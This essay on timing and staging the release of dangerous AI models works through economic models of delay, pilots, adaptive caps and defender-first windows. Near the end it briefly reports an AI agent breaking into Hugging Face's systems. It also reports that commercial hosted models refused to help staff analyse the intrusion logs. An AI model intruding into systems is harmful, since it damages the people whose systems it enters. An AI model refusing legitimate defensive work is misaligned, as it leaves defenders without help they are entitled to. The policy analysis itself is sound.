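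The policy also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If that knowledge loses half its usefulness as models grow more capable, learning first keeps risk within the limit only when safety research is more productive than in the main scenario. Software patches have the same weakness, because a patch protects the code it was written for, and programmers keep adding new code with new flaws.

Some protection requires no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models the laboratory diverting computing power from customers to safety without changing its development schedule. In the same scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though customers get worse service.

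### What can improve while access is closed

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe how a capability leads to harm in five steps: a developer builds it, users get access, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Staged release acts on users' access, while adaptation acts on the later steps and reduces the expected damage from a capability that people already have. Society can avoid dangerous use by making it harder or more expensive, defend against it so that fewer attempts succeed, and remedy the harm from those that do.

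| | Targeted phishing emails | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Detect intrusions better, agree on prosecution across borders | Criminalise interference, verify that accounts belong to humans |
| Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval for sensitive access | Use AI in defence, share information about attacks | Warn the public, label where content comes from |
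| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files mislead | Build in spare capacity, plan rapid repairs, compensate victims | Investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not quantify how well any of them works. Still, modest improvements along the chain compound. If the number of attempts, the share that succeed, and the damage from each success all fall by a fifth, expected harm falls by almost half. Halving it every six months, as in the worked example, would require reductions of that size at all three points twice a year.

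Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation usually takes planning and effort, not just time. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and partly because pedestrians became more cautious. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability secret for a year gives hospitals and power companies no reason to prepare for it. Announcing the capability gives them a reason, but it also shows attackers what is possible.

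The measures also differ in whether they require the withheld model. A company can train its staff or build spare capacity without the model, but it needs the model or something comparable to find the flaws that the model would find. Defenders therefore gain most from a delay if they have access to such a model during it. Other measures can begin only after release, because defenders must first see what attackers do.

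Restrictions also become harder to maintain as the cost of building a comparable model falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing power, and report that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Adaptations already in place when a restriction fails continue to protect people.

### How delay can increase total harm

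A developer that withholds a model usually keeps improving it or works on a successor, so if it releases the result a year later, the public may go in one step from an old model to a far more capable one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists a version of this danger among the ways a pause in development could backfire. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards, before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

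Letting capability accumulate before release raises total harm only if one large step does more damage than several small ones that add up to the same size. Suppose the public can receive twelve equal monthly improvements one at a time or all at once, and each causes one unit of harm when released alone. If harm is proportional to the size of the step, the total is 12 units either way. If harm grows with the square of the size, releasing the improvements one at a time still causes 12 units, but releasing them together causes 144.

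In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Unused computing power builds up during the pause, so the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time at each. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability. Both results assume that step risk is proportional to speed. If risk rises more steeply than speed, catching up can add risk. Nobody has measured which holds, but if society needs time to adjust to each improvement, a large improvement is more dangerous than a small one.

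The developer can release the backlog in stages, with an intermediate version first and the strongest one later. This helps if the developer still has time to stage the release when the delay ends, which it may not if a rival is about to publish a comparable model. The developer can also accumulate a much smaller backlog by not improving the model while withholding it. But users can get more out of even an unchanged model over time, so tests from the beginning of a delay may understate its abilities at the end.

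Delay also leaves people relying on weaker defences. Bostrom notes that a pause prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, some of which more advanced AI could have reduced. In the release example, if attacks that a better model would have stopped raise the monthly loss from waiting from 4 to 8, the best delay falls from 9.2 months to about 3.2. Giving selected defenders early access reduces this loss, but other organisations still bear it. This argument against delay is weaker where the withheld capability would help defenders little, or where their main difficulty is installing fixes they already have.

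Bostrom's list also includes political effects. If governments impose a pause too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A temporary measure may also become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. The same can happen at each review of a restriction, because the risk of release is immediate and the benefits come later. In the worked example, a developer that extends a nine-month delay by six months at a time loses more than it gains with every extension. Bostrom presents the effects on his list as plausible and does not estimate their likelihood. He adds that calls for a pause could also have good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

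### Discounting and the people who wait

Delay also harms people who would have benefited sooner, and Bostrom's paper focuses on this harm. He considers only people alive today and asks when launching superintelligence would maximise their life expectancy. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left. On these figures, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

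He then allows the danger to fall with time. Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today kills everyone, r the rate at which safety work reduces that probability, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting danger of 20%, the formula gives a delay of about eight months if safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, 2.6 years if it removes half, and 1.3 years if it removes 90%. If it removes only 1% a year, the formula says to launch at once. As in the release example, the longest delays go with intermediate rates of improvement.

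Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest after a system exists but before people use it widely, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. This is the part of his argument closest to a release decision. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and much slower progress after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Gan's main scenario instead puts the pause at the beginning of development. But the best start moves to month nine when Gan assumes that safety research triples in productivity as models advance and that half of early knowledge fades. The better timing therefore depends on how much safety work needs the finished system.

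Discounting does not justify delaying a release that is worth making, because delay postpones the benefits as well as the harms. At 3% a year, a loss of 100 that comes one year from now counts as about 97 today, although nobody has escaped harm. In Commey's expression for the social value of a release, moving all the benefits and harms a year later multiplies the total by the same factor. The release is still worth making, but its value falls slightly with each year of delay.

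In Bostrom's model, discounting favours a later launch when superintelligence only lengthens life, because most of the extra years lie centuries away while the danger of dying is near. If superintelligence also makes life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because delay postpones the improvement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly calls a higher discount rate a "double-edged sword" because it reduces the weight of both future extinction risk and future growth.

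People also lose different amounts by waiting. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose and more to gain from a risky one. Bostrom argues that the best delay is therefore shorter if the worst-off are given extra weight. People who are young, healthy and comfortable have more reason to wait. He observes that if such people always make the decision, they may keep postponing the launch, because each delay is reasonable for them.

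In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will still quote it to support acceleration. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view he analyses as the whole truth, but that it may be one component of a better view. In a preface to the paper, he says that he set aside the impersonal view, which counts people who might live in the future. This omission matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future lives. Bostrom cites his earlier argument that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

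A more immediate difficulty is that Bostrom's figure for the harm of waiting does not fit the models that developers were restricting in 2026. His figure assumes an AI that would end most deaths from ageing and disease. He doubts that medicine would reduce death rates quickly even with systems close to that level, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and reach patients around the world. If a model that finds software flaws is delayed by a month, people lose the repairs and other useful work they would have done with it that month, which is a far smaller loss than a month of the world's deaths. A developer that applied Bostrom's figure to such a model would release it much too early.

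## What waiting and partial release can teach

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody fixes anything in the meantime, because the developer may learn whether the model is dangerous. Economists first made this argument about irreversible uses of land, such as building on a wilderness. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that such a project can be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, provided that better information is coming. Anyone who builds now gives up the chance to act on that information, and this lost option value should be counted as a cost of building.

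### Waiting for a test

Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of being dangerous and will be useful for two periods. If it is safe, people gain 20 in each period after its release. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss of 200, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 | 16 |
| Wait one period, then release if a perfect test finds no danger | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
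| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 | −2 |
| Never release | | 0 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a simple comparison of benefits and costs would support it. Waiting for the perfect test is still better, because it gives up an expected gain of 18 but avoids an expected loss of 20. Waiting without a test is pointless, because the one remaining period of use would not justify the danger and the developer would never release.

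Real tests miss some dangers. If the test finds a danger with probability q and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 18 − 20(1 − q). This exceeds 16, the value of releasing at once, only when q is above 0.9. If the test catches four out of five dangers, waiting is worth 14, so the developer should release at once.

This standard is demanding because the delay is long. Each period of waiting loses 18, however many periods of use follow, and the test saves 20q. A test that takes a quarter of a period loses only 4.5, so it is worth running if it catches more than 22.5% of dangers. A developer can therefore gain more from a quick test of modest accuracy than from a thorough one that takes four times as long.

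The case for waiting also weakens if the developer can withdraw the capability. If the loss of 200 falls evenly over the two periods, and the developer notices the danger and closes access by the end of the first, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26, compared with 18 for waiting. Waiting is also worth less if a rival may release first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this argument about a race to build AI that matches humans at all mental work, in which the winner takes nearly everything.

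### Gradual adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the reasoning from one release to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If it comes, every sector still using the technology suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once

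gain in current output > μ · λ · η · (later loss if the sector cannot switch back)

μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is one, and η is the chance that a sector is stuck. In years without a disaster, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) and the new technology's lead in output grows, so more sectors pass the test, beginning with those that could do the least damage.

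In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, with damage of between one and five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their condition then gives these adoption paths:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will come | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
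|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption begins slowly and then speeds up. From about year 20 onwards, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly, for two reasons. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a technology that improves faster can do more harm later. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it.

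The decades in the table depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear, so they are no guide to how long to hold back a single model. If a disaster would take one year on average, the slower-growing technology would reach full adoption in about seven years under the same condition.

Other assumptions matter as much. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman fix the damage at its initial size instead of letting it grow with quality. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. They defend tying damage to quality by noting that a model that writes better language also writes better disinformation. That is plausible for a flaw-finding model too, although the number of vulnerable systems limits its damage. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth again speeds it up. They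 also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulators can prevent misuse directly.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, social media platforms may adopt too soon relative to other sectors if disinformation is profitable for them but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax delays everyone but leaves the order unchanged. A "regulatory sandbox" can change the order by letting sectors with low potential damage choose when to adopt while the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation if firms bear less than the full damage. A developer does something similar when it releases a model's harmless functions first.

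In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also favour a sandbox, but they use it to gather information. In their model, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that taxes alone cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

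### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only in use. In a laboratory, researchers can measure what a model does directly, but they cannot easily observe how people change their behaviour once everyone has the model. If a harm appears only in use, society learns nothing about it by delaying release.

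Gans's model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and causes a larger harm d if the technology is dangerous, which has probability μ. The chance of discovering the danger in the first period equals the level of adoption, from zero to one. If the planner can reverse adoption, full release is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could not learn would release only if μ were below 20%. A planner who learns from use should release at any μ up to about 32%. Above 20% she expects a loss in the first period, but she accepts it because she will then know whether to continue.

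If adoption is irreversible, the same figures support full release only when μ is below about 12%. At 20% the planner should release at half scale, and above about 23% not at all. Gans compares each case with a planner who has no way of learning:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in use | Learning favours more early adoption | Less for an optimistic planner, more for a pessimistic one |
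| Harm appears in laboratory tests | No change | Less for an optimistic planner, no change for a pessimistic one |

An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology based on current beliefs. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom right of the table. A hosted model whose harms appear quickly, but only in use, belongs in the top left, where the chance to learn is a reason to open access sooner.

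But when adoption is reversible, the best choice in the model is always full release or none, never a small pilot. This follows from the assumption that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption. In practice, the first users usually reveal more than the last. If a danger would cause an incident for one user in a thousand, a pilot with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of revealing it, and admitting another million could raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. A small pilot can therefore reveal common harms while exposing few users, but it may miss rare ones.

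### What a clean record rules out

Suppose 10,000 people use a model and cause no incident. The highest incident rate p that fits this record at the usual 95% level solves

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The developer can rule out higher rates with reasonable confidence, but not this one, and at this rate 100 million users would cause 30,000 incidents. For other pilots the bound is roughly three divided by the number of users. To rule out more than 100 incidents among 100 million users, the developer would need three million users without an incident.

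A small pilot can still shift the odds between two specific possibilities. In the invented case from the first section, the harm rate was either one event per 100,000 user-months or one per 20,000. If a thousand randomly chosen users try the model for a year, the chance of seeing no harmful events is 89% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher. A year without harm therefore raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 62%. With ten thousand users, the chances of a year without harm are 30% and 0.2%, so that result would raise the probability of the lower rate to about 99%.

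These calculations assume that early users resemble later ones and act independently. Vetting breaks the first assumption, and a jailbreak that spreads online breaks the second. The bound also applies only to the pilot period, which may end before attackers have learned to use the model.

Someone must also recognise an incident before anyone can count it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has yet imagined. Estimates based on past incidents cover only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a bomb spreading radioactive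 caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

Their mathematical model shows how repeating this process can improve on estimates drawn from history alone. It does not test whether underwriters can judge AI catastrophes accurately, and underwriters would have little past data to check their judgments against. The scenarios could be useful even without good probabilities, because a developer running a pilot needs to decide in advance which signs of harm to look for.

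### Thresholds nobody has located

A clean record at one level of exposure is even weaker evidence about a higher level, where harm may jump suddenly. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, and later Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, studied this problem for natural resources and the climate, where crossing an unknown threshold can cause lasting damage.

Suppose exposure is measured from 0 to 100 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. If 20 has proved safe, the threshold must lie in the remaining 80 points. Moving to 40 covers 20 of them, so it carries a 25% risk of crossing the threshold. If 40 also proves safe, moving to 60 carries a 33% risk, and if 60 proves safe, moving to 80 carries a 50% risk. Each safe step rules out lower thresholds, so the next step of the same size covers a larger share of the range that remains.

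The 25% figure depends on the starting assumption about where the threshold lies. If there is also an even chance that no threshold exists on the scale, the risk of moving from 20 to 40 falls to 11%. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie within any doubling of exposure from 1 to 100, the risk is 43%. Safety at 20 is consistent with all three figures, and only knowledge of how the harm arises can help a developer choose between them.

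Moving in smaller steps does not change the total chance of crossing the threshold. Going first to 30 carries a risk of 12.5%, and going on to 40 carries a further 14.3% if 30 is safe, so the total risk is still 25%. Smaller steps help if the developer notices the crossing and can act on it. It can then stop at 30, which limits the damage if harm grows with the distance past the threshold, and it can retreat if access is reversible. With open weights and a single irreversible catastrophe, the only benefit of smaller steps would be delay.

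The developer should stop raising exposure at some level. Suppose each extra point of exposure brings a lasting benefit worth 1, and crossing the threshold causes harm worth 50. At level x, the next point has a 1 in (100 − x) chance of crossing the threshold, so the expected loss is 50/(100 − x). This is less than the benefit until x reaches 50. The developer should therefore stop at 50, however many years then pass without harm, because those years provide no evidence about whether 51 is safe.

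In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, quiet years are enough to justify wider use. The two models differ because Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster is a state risk, while crossing a threshold is a step risk. If a developer widens access because of a long quiet period, it assumes that the kind of harm it fears would have appeared at the current level of access. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary fraud, but much less so for an attack that requires a user who does not yet have access.

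### Harm that appears late

The threshold calculation assumed that 20 was safe. If harm takes time to appear, the developer may already have crossed the threshold without knowing it. Matti Liski and François Salanié analyse such catastrophes, which past steps may have triggered long before anyone notices.

On the same scale of 0 to 100, suppose that once exposure has crossed the threshold, the harm has a 50% chance of becoming visible in each period. Before any observation, there is a 20% chance that an exposure of 20 was already too high. That chance falls to 11% after one quiet period, 6% after two, and 3% after three. In this case waiting does provide information, but about the step already taken.

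A developer that moves to 40 after one quiet period faces a 33% chance, rather than 25%, that the threshold is at or below 40. If harm becomes visible in the next period, there is a 33% chance that it began at 20, so the developer may have to reverse more than its latest step.

How long to wait depends on the detection lag, the time between when harm starts and when the decision-maker learns of it. If harm has a 10% chance of becoming visible in each period instead of 50%, three periods without visible harm still leave a 15% chance that 20 was too high. The developer may know as little about this lag as about the threshold. It can shorten the lag by investigating suspicious use and asking victims about past attacks, which may be less of a burden than adding months of waiting to every stage.

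### A cap that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from use and learning from time together. At each date a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Evidence arrives as scale increases and as time passes, and the two kinds can interact. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after enough time, and new evidence can change the meaning of earlier signs. If investigators find in month nine that criminals have been using a model since month three, the months that seemed quiet no longer count as evidence that it is safe.

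The technology is either good, so that society gains more as scale rises, or bad, so that society loses more. The firm is keener to scale up than society is, because it captures extra gains if the technology is good or escapes some of the harm if it is bad. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know how the firm learns and may not know its exact preferences.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale at each date. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without paying tax. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. She recalculates the cap as evidence arrives from wider use or the passage of time.

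Their first theorem states that no policy in the model, including a tax on scale, guarantees society a better outcome than the cap. A policy's guaranteed outcome is its worst result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. If the firm has no private information, no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than she would achieve. The proof shows that the cap always does at least that well. The firm may stop below the cap, but it is more eager than society to continue, so any reason it has to stop is also a good reason for society to stop.

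The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to her policy. It also assumes finitely many possible levels of scale. Among policies with the full guarantee, the adaptive cap is then the only one she never has reason to replace, whatever has happened so far. Keeping to the policy matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence the new ones.

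The theorems support the form of the rule but do not give the cap. To calculate it, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the harm at each scale, so the theorems do not reduce uncertainty about a threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They say the model can also include harms that people learn to reduce while they wait.

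The model's assumptions fit some releases better than others. It assumes that scaling is irreversible, which describes published weights well but not hosted access. It includes only one firm, so no rival can offer a substitute while the cap holds that firm back. It also assumes that the regulator can observe scale and prevent any breach of the cap, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. Finally, a cap cannot speed up a firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits.

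Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. What people learned is a good example of learning by scaling up, but the absence of significant harm has the same weaknesses as any clean record, particularly if harm appears late.

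### Phased release of ordinary software

Software companies already have statistical methods for widening access in steps. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that decides how many users should receive an update at each stage. The company first sets a budget, which is the total loss it will accept during the release, and a limit on the "risk of ruin", which is the probability of exceeding that budget. At each stage a random group of users gets the update while the others keep the old version, and comparing the groups shows whether the update helps or hurts.

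The algorithm then chooses the largest group for which the risk of using up the remaining budget stays within that stage's share of the limit. If stage t has a share Δₜ, the shares must satisfy

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ

where δ is the limit for the whole release. With a limit of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%. The group grows until it contains half of all users, the point at which the comparison is most informative.

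For example, suppose the remaining budget is 500 and the company estimates an average loss of 0.2 per user, with a standard error of 0.3. Ignoring random differences between individual users, there is a 0.5% chance that the average loss exceeds about 0.97, so the company can admit about 510 users. If the average loss in this stage is 0.2, as expected, and the stage halves the standard error, the more precise estimate allows the company to admit about 680 users in the next stage at the same 0.5% risk of exceeding the budget, even though the budget has shrunk to about 400.

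Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in 5,000 simulated releases for each of five kinds of data. In four of them, the update's average effect stayed constant, and the company exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of releases, against a limit of 5%. These included data with more extreme values than a normal curve would produce. In the fifth, the effect grew worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the limit because it chose each group based on earlier stages, when the effect was always milder. They also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data for privacy reasons. LinkedIn's own schedule roughly matched the schedule from one version of the algorithm.

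The failure in the fifth simulation matters most for a dangerous capability. Li and colleagues state that the method can fail if the effect suddenly worsens or becomes more variable. They also assume that one user's outcome does not depend on whether another user has the update. But an attacker who gets a flaw-finding model can harm people in the comparison group, or people who use neither version, so comparing the two groups would understate the damage.

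Setting a maximum loss before the release begins would be useful for a dangerous model too, since it commits the developer to a standard before commercial pressure builds. But the algorithm estimates risk from observed losses. If the only harm is a rare disaster and the first stage passes without one, the estimated loss and its variability are both zero. The algorithm would then release the model to half of all users at the next stage.

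## Whom a delay holds back: defenders, attackers and rival developers

A restriction delays people only until they get the capability another way. Suppose a developer withholds the flaw-finding model for a year, and a criminal group gets a stolen copy after three months. The group is delayed three months, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, and who can neither steal a model nor build one, is delayed the whole year. For nine months, the criminals can use the model to search her code for flaws and she cannot. If the developer had picked her as an early user and nobody had stolen the model, the same restriction would have given her a year's head start on the criminals.

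### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI models could find flaws. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program can publish it immediately, which informs users and attackers at the same time, or can tell only the vendor and wait for a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that gives the vendor a protected period before publishing the flaw. It finds that vendors typically release patches later than is best for society, and that the public body should shorten the protected period to make them patch sooner.

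An example with invented figures shows why giving a vendor a deadline to patch a flaw before it is published can be better than publishing it immediately or keeping it secret permanently. A patch that takes t months costs the vendor 36/t, because faster work is more expensive. Until the patch is ready, attacks cause losses of 4 a month if the flaw is secret, since some attackers find it on their own, and 40 a month if it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses and its customers the rest.

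| Policy | Vendor patches after | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 1.9 months | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Publish after three months | 3 months | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Never publish | 6 months | 6 | 24 | 30 |

If a software flaw will stay secret permanently, the vendor loses only 1 unit for each month it delays the patch, so it takes six months. If the flaw will be published after three months, the vendor would lose 10 units for each month past that deadline, so it finishes the patch on the last day. The flaw is never public while unpatched, so the deadline speeds up the patch purely through the threat of publication.

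If more attackers find the flaw on their own, so that losses during secrecy rise from 4 to 16 a month, the best deadline falls to about 1.9 months. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) similarly concludes that, for vendors whose updates reveal the flaws they repair, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, silence stops most attackers, but AI models make searching easier.

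The software industry settled on a deadline of 90 days for disclosing a flaw, sometimes with 30 more. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues argue that such deadlines work only if vendors patch the flaw before attackers rediscover it, and if users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an attack. They think AI is undermining both conditions.

Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure, except that attackers look for a substitute rather than the flaw, and defenders make repairs where the vendor would write a patch. A fixed end date also gives defenders a reason to hurry, which an open-ended restriction does not.

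### How long each group needs to find a substitute

Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who act only when access is cheap and easy; and defenders, who are numerous and scattered. While the developer restricts access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, so a rival's model may be good enough for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

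The random times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next month is the same however long the search has lasted. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Rates for independent routes add. A group might have a rate of 0.5 for obtaining a rival's published model, 0.25 for imitating the restricted model from its answers and 0.2 for stealing the weights. Its total rate is then 0.95, an average wait of 12.6 months. As illustrations, Commey uses this total for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months.

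To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each has access, discounted at the rate ρ:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

At his discount rate of 35% a year, attackers have the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for someone with access from the start. Access (A) always rises with the rate of finding substitutes (λ), so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes at a higher rate. This is true on average, but with these rates defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

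Restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders, but it can still be the best choice if there are many opportunistic attackers, because it holds them back most. Sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so immediate release raises their chance of having the capability by then by 39 percentage points. It raises defenders' chance by 50 points, and that of opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, by nearly 100 points.

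How much each group gains from access also matters. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at four times the defenders' rate, but each attacker gets five times as much use from the capability as each defender. Release therefore adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders'.

Safeguards can also delay a defender who already has access. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them. Hugging Face had an unusually good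 substitute because running such models is its business, whereas a small hospital would probably have had none.

### Whether defenders finish first

A defender-first window protects people only if the chosen defenders turn access into working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which defenders complete this work, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and T the length of the window. The chance that defenders finish at about time t is m·e^(−mt), and the chance that attackers have no substitute by then is e^(−st). Adding up over the window gives

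P = ∫₀ᵀ m·e^(−mt) · e^(−st) dt = m/(m + s) · [1 − e^(−(m+s)T)]

Commey sets m, the defenders' rate, at 2.5 a year, so they need 4.8 months on average. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2.2 a year, much faster than his baseline of 0.95, and so need about five and a half months on average. With a six-month window, defenders have a 48% chance of finishing first and attackers have a 42% chance. Otherwise, neither finishes before the window closes. If many defenders work at this rate, the developer should expect 48% of them to be ready in time.

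| Length of window | Commey's baseline (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) | Faster attackers (m = 2.5, s = 2.2) | Faster attackers and faster defenders (m = 5, s = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 37% | 58% |
| 6 months | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| 12 months | 70% | 53% | 69% |
| No end | 72% | 53% | 69% |

Against the faster attackers, extending the six-month window indefinitely raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, because attackers who beat the defenders usually do so early. Doubling the defenders' speed raises it by 20 points. A developer in this position would do better to pay for patch writers and testers than to hold the model back for longer. In Commey's most discouraging example, with m at 0.5 and s at 4, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and no window, however long, succeeds more than one time in nine.

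These numbers depend heavily on the exponential assumption. Under it, an attacker who waits five and a half months on average has a 37% chance of finding a substitute in the first two and a half. If attackers were certain to get one after exactly five and a half months, for example because a rival had announced a release date, defenders would finish first 68% of the time. The formula also ignores patches that don't work and early users who leak the model, which would both make a window less useful.

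### Each policy wins somewhere

Commey uses the expression for social value introduced earlier to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication of the weights with safeguards, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. He assumes that sophisticated attackers strip the safeguards from published weights. In the baseline, the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they also reduce the model's defensive value by 13%.

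Minimal restrictions are best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards then have little to prevent. As misuse grows, the best policy becomes immediate publication with safeguards, and then a defender-first window. Permanent control is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is only slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

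He also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards won in 44% of them, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Controlled access won 8% of the time with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right.

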